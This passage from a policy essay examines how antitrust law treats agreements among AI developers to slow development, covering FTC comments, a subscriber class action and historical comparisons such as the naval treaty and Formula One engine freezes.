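A law that ordered developers to slow down would largely remove this problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Encouragement from officials would not be enough. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had argued in their defence that federal officials knew of and approved their scheme to support prices. Companies may, however, lobby together for a law that would harm their competitors, because the courts protect petitions to the government. Antitrust law therefore offers little protection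 against the regulatory capture that Sacks fears.

A government order makes a slowdown legal but does not change its effect on competition. The cigarette companies obeyed an act of Congress, and according to Eckard they still competed less.

### The legal position of AI developers

American law has no exemption for agreements among AI developers to slow down, and the current administration seems unwilling to create one. Three days after Amodei asked for a waiver, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, an effort the administration called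 "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

On September 18, four paying users filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his September essay, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The users may struggle to prove an agreement, because the companies named no limit in their public replies. A detailed private timetable would make a similar case much stronger.

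Companies have little official guidance on how they may cooperate with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024, calling them outdated, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan. Medical suppliers did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ProMarket. A favourable answer makes a government lawsuit unlikely but does not rule one out. Felstead argued in an earlier article for Lawfare that uncertainty alone can deter companies from cooperating on safety.

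Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. According to the summary of *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He may well be right about shared tests and security methods, but he is much less likely to be right about a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

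In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them with pacing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). But the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

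The law that Amodei asked Congress for in November would avoid much of this difficulty because it would bind each company separately. In principle, a state law such as SB 27 would too. Companies would still need to be careful in private talks about how to comply.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Did the order freeze? | What competitors used instead | How followers could catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
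| Cigarette advertising | No, though customers became more loyal to their brands | Print advertising and price | Other media and cheap generics |
| Naval treaty | Yes in battleships, no in cruisers | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | Only in ships without a fixed total |
| Formula One engines | Mostly from 2014 to 2016, but not among teams from 2022 to 2025 | The design of the rest of the car | A few upgrades at first, extra ones for followers since 2026 |
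| Carmakers' agreements | No visible effect on the order | Price, styling and power | Not through cleaner exhausts, unless they were outside the agreement |

The ranking of competitors held most firmly in battleships, where the treaty fixed each country's total and no country could earn a larger one. It held less well where competitors could win in other ways. Philip Morris overtook Reynolds without television advertising, and McLaren beat Mercedes with the same engine.

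A cap on research compute would also leave AI developers other ways to compete. But compute probably matters more to the next AI model than television advertising mattered to a cigarette brand, so trailing developers might find it harder to make up for the restriction. The early Formula One hybrids may be the closest comparison in this respect, because the engine was so important that Mercedes's rivals could seldom win by improving the rest of the car.

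Timing also mattered. Mercedes was ahead when the FIA restricted engine changes, and Britain secured equality with the United States before the American ships were ready. A developer that expects to lose its lead within a year would have a similar reason to want a limit soon.
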